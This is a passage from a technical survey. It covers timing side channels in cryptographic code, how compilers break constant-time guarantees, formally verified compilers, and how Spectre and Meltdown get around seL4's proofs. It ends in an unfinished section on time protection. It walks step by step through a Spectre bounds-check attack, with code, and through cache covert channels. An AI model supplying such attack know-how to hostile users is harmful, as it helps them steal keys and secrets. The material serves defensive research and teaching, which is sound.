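One step in Kyber turns each 0 bit of a secret message into the number 0 and each 1 bit into 1,665. The reference code made a mask from the bit and combined it with 1,665 using AND. Clang versions 15 to 18 detected that this was a test of one bit. With several common settings on x86, including `-Os`, which favours small code, they produced a branch that loaded 1,665 only if the bit was 1.

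The recipient of a Kyber message runs this step on the message it has just decrypted. An attacker can send specially made ciphertexts and use the time each takes to tell whether it decrypted to a particular message. Enough of these timings reveal the recipient's long-term key. Purnal's program, running on the same laptop as the victim, recovered an ML-KEM-512 key in about ten minutes by timing only the decryption operation as a whole.

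With the usual optimization settings, `-O2` and `-O3`, the binary contained both the code with the branch and a safe version that processes several numbers at once. The processor seemed to run the safe version.

A related leak, called KyberSlash, arose because Kyber's reference code broke the constant-time rules by dividing secret-dependent numbers by the constant 3,329. Compilers usually hide this mistake because they replace division by a constant with multiplication and shifts, which are normally constant-time. But some use a division instruction when asked for small code, and researchers used the resulting timing differences to recover keys on two Arm processors.

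### Defences in use

The surest way to keep a compiler from changing code is to write it in assembly. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who replied to Purnal's report, recommends putting as much as possible in separate assembly files. He also argues that assembly is easier to verify than C, because a proof doesn't have to cover C's complicated rules or a compiler. But programmers must write and check a new version for each architecture, so libraries usually have assembly only for the most popular ones.

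A programmer can instead put a few assembly instructions inside C code. RustCrypto, a collection of Rust cryptographic libraries, does the equivalent for conditional moves on x86 and Arm, but makes no guarantee for other processors. According to its manual, GCC does not parse the instructions in inline assembly. LLVM may be different. A participant in *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support* pointed out that LLVM's x86 back end can inspect and replace inline assembly.

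Optimisation barriers work on any architecture. Bernstein's version uses a global variable that always holds 0 but is declared `volatile`, so the compiler must allow for its value changing at any time. The code computes `x & (1 ^ barrier)` instead of `x & 1`. The result is the same, but the compiler can't assume that it is only one bit, which removes the reason to turn it into a branch condition.

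The barrier has to be in the right place. Another developer, Falko Strenzke, proposed code for Kyber that applied the barrier only after extracting the bit and making the mask. Bernstein noted that a compiler could still test the bit and branch, which would take four instructions instead of five. *[RFC] Constant Time Execution Guarantees in LLVM*, an earlier proposal to LLVM's developers, calls barriers a "rabbit hole", because better optimisers may force programmers to keep adding more.

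Developers can also check the finished binary. Bernstein recommends TIMECOP, which runs a program and reports branches and memory addresses that depend on data marked as secret. By late June 2024 it was automatically checking 1,307 implementations in SUPERCOP, his collection of cryptographic benchmarks. But TIMECOP checks only the paths that the program takes during the test, and a clean result applies only to that binary, so anyone who compiles the same source with another compiler version or setting needs to check again. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest that each library's developers list the compilers, settings and processors they have tested.

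### A proposed fix in LLVM

These defences try to hide the programmer's intention from the compiler, whereas in August 2025 Trail of Bits proposed a way to state it explicitly. A programmer would write `__builtin_ct_select(bit, x, y)`, and Clang would translate this into a special instruction that the optimisation passes do not change. The back end would then produce a conditional move on 64-bit x86, its equivalent on 64-bit Arm, and masked arithmetic on processors that have neither.

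Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* reports early results from ETH Zurich researchers, who used the tests from *Breaking Bad*. The proposed builtin kept code constant-time at every optimisation level they tried and hardly slowed most cryptographic operations. In the proposal's discussion, however, Trail of Bits acknowledged that the RISC-V back end might still turn some of the masked arithmetic into branches.

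The builtin protects only the choice. The compiler could still add a branch to the code that calculates the secret bit, such as a comparison of two numbers. The proposal does not cover division or memory addresses that depend on secrets. Some Arm and Intel processors guarantee that instructions run in constant time only in a special mode, which the program would have to turn on separately.

Eli Friedman, who reviews code for LLVM, objected that the compiler would have no general notion of a secret value. He preferred a new type for secrets that permits only safe operations. He thought suppressing one or two optimisations would probably solve 99% of the problems, but doubted that cryptographers would be satisfied with 99%. Another participant replied that they would be thrilled, since most of them write in C and now have to deal with all the problems themselves. Several people supported secret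 types as a long-term goal, but Trail of Bits considered them too large a change for this proposal. Its argument for starting small seems strong, because secret types would need a safe way to choose between values anyway.

Developers were still revising the code on 22 May 2026, when Alexandre (2026), in *[clang] [llvm] [ConstantTime] Native ct.select support for ARM64 (PR #166706)*, posted a new version of the Arm part. LLVM 23.1.0, released later, appears not to include the feature. LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for that version do not list `__builtin_ct_select` among the new builtins, and LLVM's own notes do not list the matching instruction. Neither set of notes lists every change, so code should check whether the compiler supports the builtin and use a barrier or assembly if it does not.

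## Can a compiler be proved to preserve constant-time behaviour?

Barriers, hand-written assembly and binary checks each protect one piece of code at a time. A proof that a compiler preserves constant-time behaviour would cover every program it compiles, because constant-time source code would always become constant-time machine code. Researchers have proved this for a few compilers, but not for GCC or LLVM. Most of these proofs do not cover what a processor does when it guesses the outcome of a branch.

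### Comparing two runs

A leakage trace is a list of what a run reveals through timing, according to some model of the processor. In the usual model, the trace records the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access, but not the values that the program reads or writes. A program is constant-time if any two runs that differ only in their secrets have the same trace. In symbols, let s ~ s′ mean that the starting states s and s′ have the same public inputs. Program P is constant-time when, for all s and s′,

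s ~ s′ ⇒ trace(P, s) = trace(P, s′).

An ordinary correctness theorem compares one run of the compiled program with one run of the source. Suppose the source uses a mask to choose x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0, and the compiler turns the mask into a branch:

| | Secret bit is 1 | Secret bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source: result | x | y |
| Source: trace | empty | empty |
| Compiled: result | x | y |
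| Compiled: trace | "did not jump" | "jumped" |

Both compiled runs give the right result, so the compiler is correct. The leak is visible only when comparing the two columns. As with confidentiality in seL4, refinement alone is not enough to prove that constant-time behaviour is preserved.

One remedy would be to treat the trace as part of the program's output and forbid the compiler to change it, but this would rule out many useful optimisations. For example, keeping a value in a register instead of loading it twice removes an address from the trace, which is harmless as long as the decision to do so doesn't depend on a secret.

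### Cubes and functions

Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte (2018), in *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures*, introduced a proof method that follows two runs of the source that differ only in their secrets, alongside the two matching runs of the compiled program. Each of the four runs has a state before and after a given step, and these eight states are usually drawn as the corners of a cube. The proof assumes that the two source runs leak the same thing in this step. It must then show that the two compiled runs also leak the same thing, and that they take the same number of steps so that they stay aligned.

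It is often easier to find a function F that computes the compiled program's trace from the source's:

trace(C, s) = F(trace(S, s)).

If two source traces are equal, applying F to both gives equal results, so the compiled program is constant-time too. The proof writer has to consider only one run at a time. F deletes an address where the compiler removed a load, and flips a branch outcome where it inverted a condition.

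No such function exists for the compiler in the table. The source's trace is empty for both values of the bit, so F would have to turn the same empty list into two different traces.

### A modified CompCert

*Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) applies these methods to CompCert 3.4 for x86 processors. It proves that if a C program is constant-time and has no undefined behaviour, the assembly code is also constant-time. The compiler doesn't need to know which data are secret.

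CompCert had to be changed before it could be proved to preserve constant-time behaviour, because it sometimes added branches of its own. The x86 instructions it used could convert only signed 32-bit integers to floating-point numbers, so for unsigned ones CompCert tested whether the number was below 2^31 and handled larger numbers separately. On 32-bit processors, it compared the upper halves of two 64-bit numbers first, and the lower halves only if the upper ones were equal. The modified compiler uses conditional moves instead of these branches.

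Most of CompCert's passes turned out to change the trace in simple ways:

| Effect on the trace | Passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | renumbering the program's instructions |
| Deletes some entries | 5 | reusing a value instead of loading it again |
| Replaces addresses with new ones | 2 | arranging local variables on the stack |
| Makes other predictable changes | 3 | copying a function's body into its callers |
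| Inverts some branch outcomes | 1 | putting the code in a linear order |

The team used the cube directly only for the last of these, and found it unpleasant to work with. For the others, they could reuse much of CompCert's correctness proof. The additions came to about 13,500 lines, or 14% of the development, and took half a person-year. In tests on cryptographic programs, code produced by the modified compiler ran on average 1.45% slower than code produced by the original.

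The proof covers 17 of CompCert's 20 passes. It leaves out the pass that sets the order in which C expressions are evaluated, the one that moves local variables out of memory, and the one that removes unused global variables. The compiler does not support switch statements or functions that take or return whole structures, but programmers can usually avoid both in cryptographic code.

### Jasmin and Bedrock2

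Cryptographers often write assembly because it runs faster than code compiled by CompCert. Jasmin is a language and compiler designed for them. As Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues explain in *The Last Mile* (2019), Jasmin programmers choose individual machine instructions but can still use loops, functions and named variables. The compiler translates this code predictably and has a correctness proof. Almeida and colleagues used Jasmin to write a verified version of ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard method of encrypting web traffic, that was faster than the fastest unverified code. When Barthe and colleagues compared Jasmin with C code compiled by their version of CompCert, Jasmin's ChaCha20 was 20 times as fast on long messages, partly because CompCert doesn't support instructions that process several numbers at once.

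Researchers have also proved that Jasmin's compiler preserves constant-time behaviour. However, *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody had updated that proof, which is more than ten thousand lines long, for the latest versions of the compiler.

These proofs assume that a program's inputs determine its trace, but source languages often leave some choices to the compiler, such as where in memory to put a temporary buffer. Using the buffer leaks its address. Two runs with the same inputs can then have different traces, so the program fails the two-run definition even though it reveals no secret. But the definition can't ignore the address, because a compiler could make it depend on a secret.

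*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) solves this by defining constant time in terms of single runs. For example, a program that reads a public username u and a secret passphrase p is constant-time if there is one function f such that the trace is f(u), whatever p is. If f could depend on p, any leak would pass, because one could pick a different function for each passphrase, such as the function that always returns that passphrase. For choices left to the compiler, the paper adds an oracle, a function that stands in for the compiler and supplies each address. Once the oracle is fixed, the inputs determine the trace again.

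Using this approach, they proved that the compiler for Bedrock2, a C-like language, preserves constant-time behaviour down to RISC-V machine code. They also proved that several cryptographic routines are constant-time and combined the results into one theorem. Anyone relying on the theorem has to trust only the proof checker and the description of RISC-V and what it leaks. The theorem applies only to programs that finish.

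### When the processor guesses

So far, the traces contain only what happens when the processor follows the program. Real processors predict which way a branch will go and start executing instructions on that path before the outcome is known. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results, but effects on the cache remain, and Spectre attacks exploit these.

Speculative constant time is a stronger property that takes this into account. It assumes that the attacker controls every guess, and also controls which data the program reads or overwrites if a wrong guess leads it outside an array. Let d be a list of these decisions. A program is speculatively constant-time when, for all s, s′ and d,

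s ~ s′ ⇒ trace(P, s, d) = trace(P, s′, d).

Programmers can do this with fences, which stop the processor from executing later instructions early, but fences are slow. Speculative load hardening is usually faster. If the processor mispredicts a branch, a conditional move sets a flag, and the program combines that flag with loaded values to turn them into a harmless constant. If programmers protect only the values that need it, the slowdown can be very small, about 1% for one ML-KEM implementation.

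Compilers can undo this protection too. When Arranz Olmos and colleagues compiled a hardened C function with GCC at its first optimisation level, GCC removed the flag because it is always 0 and has no effect in normal execution. Switching optimisation off does not solve the problem, because in another example unoptimised GCC copied a function's arguments from registers to memory, where a wrong guess by the processor could expose them.

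Van der Wall and Meyer (2024), in *SNIP*, found the same kind of weakness when they tried to prove register allocation correct. A processor has few registers, so a compiler often has to "spill" a variable, which means saving it in memory and loading it back later. Here the compiler spills a public length while the program copies eight secret bytes:

```
saved = length;               /* added by the compiler */
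for (i = 0; i < 8; i++)
    buf[i] = secret[i];
length = saved;               /* added by the compiler */
if (length < 64) { ... }
```

Suppose `saved` comes directly after `buf` in memory. If the processor wrongly predicts that the loop continues, it copies a ninth byte, which overwrites `saved`. It then loads this secret byte into `length` and branches on it, revealing whether the byte is below 64. In the source program, `length` is never in memory, so the extra copy cannot overwrite it.

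An attacker would find it hard to induce exactly these guesses on a real processor, but van der Wall and Meyer confirmed the underlying weakness in code that a mainstream compiler produced from the libsodium library. They designed an analysis that finds and repairs such leaks after register allocation, and proved that register allocation with these repairs preserves speculative constant time. They proved the same for dead-code elimination, which removes instructions that have no effect on the result.

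Jasmin avoids this problem because its programmers do their own spilling, but Arranz Olmos and colleagues found a different one. To save memory, Jasmin's compiler can put two arrays in the same space if the program never needs both at once. Suppose a program stores a secret in the first array, finishes with it and then fills the second array with zeros. If the processor wrongly predicts that the filling loop is already over, it skips the loop and reads the old secret as if it were public. The same could happen in a typical signing function, which processes a secret key before it prepares an array for the public message.

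The team solved this by making the rules for source programs stricter. Programmers must now assume that an array they haven't yet filled could contain any data the attacker chooses. The team updated Jasmin's checker for speculative constant time to enforce this. In libjade, Jasmin's cryptographic library, only ML-KEM needed changes, and these did not slow it down.

With the stricter rules, they proved that nine simplified versions of Jasmin's passes preserve speculative constant time, including the one that shares memory between arrays. Each attack on the compiled program needs a matching attack on the source, so the proofs need a function that translates the attacker's decisions as well as one that maps source traces to compiled traces. The team showed that, under mild conditions, this method and a speculative version of the cube can prove exactly the same things, so researchers can use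 whichever is more convenient.

Nobody has yet extended the proof to the full Jasmin compiler. The team expects all the compiler's passes to preserve the property, but thinks the proof would be even larger than the existing one for ordinary constant time. *dfence* (August 2026), which adds a more selective kind of fence to RISC-V processors, still described such proofs as an active research topic. Work on CompCert is at an earlier stage. *Towards Robust Secure Compilation in Presence of Speculative Execution* (2026) proposes adding speculation to its model of programs and inserting a barrier after every branch.

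### A security proof for ML-KEM's assembly code

A constant-time program can still use a broken encryption method. Cryptographers therefore also prove that the method is secure, usually by describing a game. In the game for ML-KEM, the attacker receives an encrypted secret and a value that is either that secret or a random one. The attacker can have any other ciphertext decrypted and must then guess whether the value is the real secret. The method is secure if no practical attacker can do noticeably better than chance.

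Researchers had already proved IND-CCA security for the source code of a fast Jasmin implementation of ML-KEM, which the messaging app Signal uses. Arranz-Olmos, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to its x86-64 assembly in *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM*. The main difficulty was that ML-KEM draws random numbers until it gets suitable ones, so there is no limit on how long it might run, while Jasmin's formal description covered only deterministic programs that finish. The team wrote a new description that includes randomness and proved the compiler correct again. This implies that an attacker who could break the IND-CCA security of the assembly could also break that of the source.

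The attacker in this game sees only the program's outputs, so the theorem doesn't rule out timing attacks like the one Purnal used against Kyber. The team explicitly leaves side channels for later work.

### What the model leaves out

Every proof of constant time depends on its model of what the processor leaks. In the model used for CompCert, arithmetic leaks nothing. In *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023), Gu and Shacham tested this assumption on a fixed-point arithmetic library that other researchers had verified as constant-time in 2016. On an Arm Cortex-A53, a core found in many phones, the library's running time clearly depended on its inputs. The processor took an extra cycle to multiply two numbers if both were more than 32 bits long. Arm's manual for the core didn't mention this. As Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues note in *Let's DOIT* (2025), programmers can avoid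 variable-time arithmetic only if they know which instructions take variable time.

The proofs also reach few users. The CompCert proof covers only x86, the Bedrock2 proof covers only RISC-V, and developers who want Jasmin's guarantees have to rewrite their code in a new language. Signal's use of Jasmin shows that some will do this for a small, important routine, but most cryptographic code is still written in C and compiled with GCC or LLVM.

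### Transforming and checking code without a full proof

For the FreeSBee research project, Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that repairs timing leaks in ordinary C code. The programmer marks the secret variables, and the analysis tool Astrée finds everything that might depend on them. A new pass in CompCert then removes branches on secrets by computing both sides and selecting the right result. For example, a password check that stops at the first wrong character reveals how many characters were right. The pass changes it to go through the whole password and record whether any character was wrong.

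The team tested the pipeline on a door opener that uses AES encryption and runs on a RISC-V processor. One AES function returned early if a secret-dependent number was zero. Removing this shortcut reduced the standard deviation of the decryption time from 78.8 to 19.3 cycles. In a simple timing model, the shortest and longest possible times were about 64,000 and 106,000 cycles before the change, and both were 200,000 after it.

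Statistical tests on the real processor still found signs of a leak, because secret data determined which table entries the function read. The team rewrote the lookups by hand so that each one touched every part of the table. The tests then found no leak, but decryption in the simple model took more than five times as long. The processor's multiplication time also varies with its inputs, which the pipeline doesn't address.

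The evidence for the pipeline combines proofs and tests. Researchers have proved that part of the new pass keeps programs correct. For the later passes, the team relies on a proof by Barthe and colleagues for x86, although the door opener uses RISC-V.

Another option is to verify each binary instead of the compiler. Gu and Shacham did this for a modified WebAssembly compiler, using an automatic checker on the Arm code it produces. *Granite* (2026) describes a RISC-V checker that is proved to accept only programs that are constant-time under its leakage model, though it may reject some safe programs. It approved a version of the Salsa20 cipher, compiled from C with a standard compiler, in less than a second. In *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025), Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues work on formal foundations for tools that check speculative constant time.

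A binary check has to be repeated after every compilation, and a failure may be hard to trace back to the source code. But the check works with the compilers people already use, and for a routine as small as a cipher it is fast enough to run on every build. For most cryptographic libraries, checking the binary seems a more realistic way to get a proof about the code they ship than switching to a verified compiler.

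## How do Spectre and Meltdown leak data from a kernel whose isolation is proved?

Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, make a processor read secret data during work that it later discards. The processor restores its registers afterwards but not its caches, so an attacker can recover the secret by timing memory accesses. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so it doesn't rule out either attack.

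### Caches and guesses

A read from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, while a read from a cache takes far fewer. Caches hold data in blocks called lines, typically 64 or 128 bytes long.

An attacker can use the difference in speed to spy on another program. In Flush+Reload, the attacker removes a line from the cache, lets the victim run and then times a read from that line. A fast read means that the victim used the line. This requires memory that both programs can read, such as a shared library. Without shared memory, the attacker can fill part of the cache with its own data and see which data the victim pushes out.

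Spectre combines this with wrong branch predictions. Transient execution, the work a processor does after a wrong guess and then discards, can include many instructions. In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), Kocher, Genkin and colleagues put up to 188 simple instructions between a branch and the code they wanted to run transiently, and their attack still worked.

### Spectre and the bounds check

The simplest form of Spectre uses code like this, where `x` comes from a program that the victim does not trust:

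```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The code is correct, because the check stops `x` from pointing outside `array1`. An attacker can still use it to read a secret byte elsewhere in the victim's memory:

1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of `x`, so the predictor expects the check to succeed.
2. The attacker pushes `array1_size` and `array2` out of the cache, for example by reading a lot of other memory.
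3. The attacker calls the code again with `x` equal to the secret's address minus the address of `array1`. Now `array1[x]` is the secret byte. Suppose it is 84, the code for the letter T.
4. While the processor waits for `array1_size`, it guesses that `x` is in range. It reads 84, multiplies it by 256 and reads `array2[21504]`, which brings that line into the cache.
5. The value of `array1_size` arrives and the guess turns out to be wrong. The processor restores its registers, so `y` never changes.
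6. The attacker times a read from `array2[0]`, `array2[256]`, `array2[512]` and so on. Only the read from `array2[21504]` is fast, so the secret is 21,504 ÷ 256 = 84.

Multiplying the secret byte by 256 makes each of its 256 possible values select a different cache line. The secret has to be in the cache already, or the processor may not read it in time. The attacker can often get it into the cache by getting the victim to use it.

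An unoptimised version of the Spectre attack read about 10 KB per second on a laptop. At that rate, an attacker who knows where a 32-byte key is stored can read it in about 3 milliseconds. Kocher and colleagues found the vulnerability in processors from Intel and AMD, and in Arm-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm.

They also wrote a JavaScript version that read memory belonging to the Chrome browser. JavaScript has no instruction for emptying the cache, so they emptied the relevant part with about 2,000 ordinary reads. Because Chrome deliberately made its clock imprecise to prevent timing attacks, they made their own from a second thread that did nothing but count.

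These tests did not attack a kernel, but Google Project Zero, a security team that discovered the attacks independently, did. It used the bounds-check form of Spectre to read a Linux kernel's memory from an ordinary program at about 2,000 bytes per second.

### Spectre through indirect branches

An indirect branch jumps to an address stored in a register or in memory, so the processor has to predict the destination, using a table of recent ones. On the Intel processors that Kocher and colleagues tested, programs running on the same core shared this table. An attacker could therefore influence where the victim's next jump would transiently go by making jumps in its own memory.

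The attacker makes the processor speculatively run a gadget, a short piece of the victim's own code that leaks data when run this way. In a test on Windows, the gadget was nine bytes of a standard library, which decode as two additions. The first read memory at an address the attacker chose, and the second used the result as part of another address, which left a trace in the cache. The victim program had no bug and had not been written to make the attack easier.

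### Meltdown

Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's address space, marked off limits, so that they didn't have to switch address maps at every system call. On Linux and OS X, the kernel's part covered all of the machine's physical memory, including other programs' data.

If a program reads a forbidden address, the processor raises an exception and the program never receives the value. But *Meltdown*, by Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, showed that on Intel processors the next few instructions could use the value before the exception took effect. The attacker's code uses the value to choose which of 256 memory locations to read, then times a read of each to find out which one that was, as in Spectre. The locations are 4,096 bytes apart, the size of a page, because processors sometimes load neighbouring data automatically, but not across page boundaries. Depending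 on the machine, the attack read between 3.2 and 503 KB per second.

| | Spectre, bounds check | Spectre, indirect branch | Meltdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose code reads the secret? | the victim's | the victim's | the attacker's |
| May that code normally read it? | yes | yes | no |
| What goes wrong? | wrong guess about a condition | wrong guess about a destination | late enforcement of a ban |

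Meltdown is easier to fix than Spectre. A processor can block the program's reads of kernel memory sooner, or the kernel can remove its data from the program's address space. Neither change stops Spectre, because there the victim reads its own secrets, which it is allowed to do.

### What seL4's theorems still establish

seL4 on 64-bit x86 had no proof when the attacks became public. An announcement to the seL4 community in July 2018 reported a functional correctness proof for it, without the security proofs that existed for Arm. x86 still has no confidentiality proof, so Meltdown on Intel processors never threatened a version of seL4 that had one.

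Spectre affects the Tegra X2, a chip for which the kernel's 64-bit Arm version has a verified configuration. The confidentiality proof for that version dates from 2026. The chip contains Cortex-A57 cores, on which Google Project Zero demonstrated the basic principle of Spectre's bounds-check attack within a single program.

Suppose a secret byte is 84 in one of the confidentiality theorem's two runs and 85 in the other. In the theorem's model of the hardware, the state visible to the attacker's partition is the same in both runs. On a real chip, a different cache line is fast to read in each run. The model omits read times, so the theorem is still true but does not imply that the byte is safe.

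Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, explain that no experiment can refute a theorem, because it is a deduction about a model, but one successful attack refutes the claim that a computer in the real world keeps secrets.

Bounds checks inside the kernel have a similar limit. The functional correctness proof implies that seL4 never reads outside an array, but its model covers only instructions that the processor completes. Instructions that the processor runs and then discards may still read outside an array.

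Spectre and Meltdown don't affect functional correctness or integrity, because transient instructions reveal data without changing the program's results or the contents of memory. But the leaked data can compromise the wider system. For example, an attacker who reads an administrator's password can log in and ask a trusted program to change the settings. The integrity theorem still holds, because the trusted program has the authority to change them. A program that reads a capability out of kernel memory can't use it, though, because the kernel stores capabilities and checks them itself.

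Spectre falls outside seL4's proof because it uses a channel that is not in the model, and the seL4 Foundation limits the theorem's conclusion to the channels in the model. One could argue that Spectre instead makes an assumption of the proof false, if the proof is read as assuming that the model captures every relevant channel.

The answer changes for a proof that claims to cover timing. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of this code:

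```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) { r = a[i]; }
```

One could model the cache and prove that the code affects only the parts of it that can hold `i`, `r` and the array `a`. If the model ignores transient execution, the proof succeeds but relies on a false assumption about the cache, because a real processor can transiently load data from beyond the end of `a`. Ordinary constant-time proofs, such as the one for CompCert, rely on the same kind of false assumption if someone uses them to claim protection against Spectre, which is why researchers developed speculative constant time.

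By contrast, seL4's existing proofs can stay as they are, and it needs only an additional theorem about timing.

### How kernels responded

Windows, Linux and OS X dealt with Meltdown by removing most kernel memory from each program's address space, a technique usually called kernel page-table isolation. Only the small part needed to enter and leave the kernel remains, and the kernel switches to a full map on entry. The Linux version grew out of KAISER, which researchers had designed to hide the kernel's location from attackers. Lipp and colleagues found that KAISER also blocked most of Meltdown.

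The slowdown comes from switching maps at each system call and interrupt, so it is small for programs that rarely call the kernel. Zephyr Project's *CONFIG_X86_KPTI*, a page of documentation for another small operating system, warns of extra memory use and a "significant performance cost" for both operations.

seL4 adopted the same approach in April 2018, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018). It is on by default for 64-bit x86, and users can turn it off if their processor is not vulnerable.

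Indirect branches needed different defences. *PerSpectron* (2026) describes one called retpoline, which replaces each indirect branch with a call and a return arranged so that any wrong prediction lands in a harmless loop. Intel and AMD also added controls that limit how programs influence each other's predictions, but these can be slow.

seL4 has a cheaper option because it is so small. Apart from returns from functions, its only indirect branches came from jump tables, which compilers use for code that chooses between many cases. The developers told the compiler not to produce any. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Configurations* recommends this over Intel's hardware restriction, whose performance penalty it calls "prohibitive".

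But this protects only the kernel. To stop programs from attacking each other through indirect branches, seL4 can erase the predictor's stored destinations whenever it switches programs. This option is off by default, and the seL4 Foundation, which calls it "extremely expensive", recommends it only when absolutely necessary. On a multicore machine, users need another setting to stop a program on one core from retraining the predictor used by another core. The default x86 settings therefore protect the kernel from this form of Spectre but leave programs exposed to one another, even though isolating programs is seL4's main purpose.

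Neither measure addresses the bounds-check form of Spectre. Fences after risky checks do, but they slow programs down, so researchers have proposed changes to processors. Designs such as InvisiSpec keep the effects of transient reads out of the cache until the processor confirms its prediction. Others, such as NDA, allow the read but stop its result from reaching any instruction that could reveal it.

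The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* lists the defences against both attacks as unverified when they first appeared. Functional correctness proofs could show at most that the defences don't break the kernel. The proofs' model has no transient execution, so evidence that the defences stop leaks has to come from experiments on real processors. Time protection would go further by clearing or dividing all the hardware state that programs share, but Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* reports that x86 processors lack instructions to flush much of it.

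### Attacks on patched processors

Later processors have built-in defences. Recent Intel chips, for instance, label each stored branch destination with the privilege level of the code that created it, to stop ordinary programs from influencing the kernel's predictions. Attacks published in 2025 got around such defences.

Branch Privilege Injection, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in May 2025, gets around Intel's labels. The processor updates its predictor shortly after a branch has run. If a program trains a branch and then immediately calls the kernel, the update can arrive after the switch and receive the kernel's label. The attack affects Intel processors from the ninth generation onwards. It read memory at 5.6 KB per second on an up-to-date Ubuntu system. Intel fixed it with new microcode, which slowed one generation of processors by up to 2.7% in the researchers' tests.

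Training Solo, published the same month by researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, shows that correct labels would not be enough. The attacker gets the kernel to run branches that cause later mispredictions in the kernel, instead of training the predictor with the attacker's own branches. The attack leaked up to 17 KB per second on recent Intel processors. The fixes combine new microcode with changes to the kernel and compilers.

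The transient scheduler attacks that AMD announced in July 2025 are more like Meltdown. On Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors, a read can appear to finish before its data is valid. Later instructions then briefly use leftover data, possibly from the kernel or another program, and their timing can reveal it. AMD's fix needs new microcode and a kernel that clears the affected buffers when it switches between programs.

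VMScape, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in September 2025, affects cloud computers, where customers rent virtual machines on shared hardware. Processors kept a virtual machine's predictions apart from those of the host's kernel, but not fully from those of the ordinary program that manages the virtual machine. A malicious customer could read that program's memory, which may include encryption keys. The attack affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's older Coffee Lake. It leaked only 32 bytes per second on Zen 4, but that is enough to read a 32-byte key in one second once the attacker has found it. Linux now erases the predictor's stored destinations before it returns from a virtual machine to the managing program.

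*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) uses remote timers to exploit leaks in the cloud, including through Spectre. Making the local clock imprecise, as Chrome did, offers less protection if attackers can get precise timing from elsewhere.

Vendor fixes have blocked particular attacks but not the whole class. The original Meltdown no longer works on a patched system or on newer Intel processors. But three of the four attacks from 2025 got past defences meant to isolate branch predictions, seven years after Spectre became public. Users of a verified kernel need microcode and kernel updates as much as anyone else.

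One reason is that nobody has specified what a processor must keep secret. Intel responded to the original attacks by saying that the affected devices were "operating as designed". Heiser and Yarom argued in *Insecure by design* (2018) that this was the problem, because a processor can satisfy its instruction set architecture completely and still leak data. They called for a stricter agreement between hardware and software, which researchers have since developed into leakage contracts.

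## Can an operating system be proved free of timing leaks between programs?

Programs leak secrets through timing because they share caches, predictors and other hardware. An operating system can prevent this if the processor lets it divide or reset everything the programs share. In 2023, researchers at UNSW Sydney and their partners proved that any kernel meeting certain conditions has no such leaks. They have not finished proving that seL4 meets those conditions, and the x86 and Arm processors they tested lack some of the hardware support seL4 would need.

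### Time protection

In 2018 and 2019, Ge, Yarom, Heiser and colleagues argued that operating systems should provide time protection, just as they already provide memory protection. *Time Protection* defines this as a set of mechanisms that stop activity in one security domain from affecting the speed of another. A security domain is a group of programs that the system isolates from the rest, like a partition in seL4's confidentiality theorem.

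The team designed for the worst case, in which one domain contains a Trojan, a program that has access to a secret and is written to leak it. The Trojan might fill a small part of a cache to send one number and a large part to send another. A spy program in a second domain then times its own memory accesses to detect how much of its data the Trojan pushed out of the cache. A system that blocks this also blocks accidental leaks through the same hardware. It blocks Spectre attacks between domains too, since these need a timing channel to get the secret out.

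### Dividing a cache by colour

The larger caches sit outside the processor's cores and use physical addresses. The operating system chooses which physical memory each domain gets, so it can divide these caches between domains, a technique called cache colouring.

The x86 processor in the team's tests had a second-level cache of 256 KiB with 64-byte lines. The cache consists of 512 sets of 8 lines each, and an address determines which set its data must go into. Operating systems hand out memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB. One page contains 64 lines, which go into 64 neighbouring sets, so there are 512 ÷ 64 = 8 separate groups of sets, or colours. In general, a cache of size S with w lines per set and pages of size P has

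S ÷ (w × P) colours, here 256 KiB ÷ (8 × 4 KiB) = 8.

A page's colour is the remainder when its number is divided by 8. Pages 3 and 11 both have colour 3 and compete for the same sets, but page 4 never competes with either. If the operating system gives colours 0 to 3 to one domain and 4 to 7 to another, neither can push the other's data out of this cache.

Colouring fails for the first-level data cache, which holds 32 KiB and also has 8 lines per set. By the same formula, it has 32 ÷ (8 × 4) = 1 colour, so every page competes with every other. First-level caches, branch predictors and the TLB also generally use virtual addresses, which programs choose. The kernel therefore has to flush them (reset them to a fixed state) whenever it switches domains.

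### The kernel as a shared resource

Colouring the programs' memory is not enough, because the programs all use the same kernel code. In one test, a Trojan sent 395 bits per second by choosing which system calls to make, since each call brought different kernel code into the cache. The solution was to give each domain its own copy of the kernel in its own colours. On x86, the copies still shared about 9.5 KiB of data per core, which they needed to hand over the processor.

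Flushing can itself leak information, because the processor must first write modified cache lines back to memory, which takes longer if the previous program modified more data. The kernel therefore pads each switch by waiting until a fixed time after the timer interrupt that started the switch, long enough for the slowest possible case. It also blocks interrupts that belong to other domains. Otherwise a Trojan could set a timer to go off during the spy's turn and send 0.9 bits per turn by choosing when it goes off.

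### Results on x86 and Arm

The team measured how much a spy could learn from each attempt, in thousandths of a bit. "Closed" means that any remaining leak was either indistinguishable from measurement noise or too small for their tool to resolve.

| Shared hardware | x86, unprotected | x86, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
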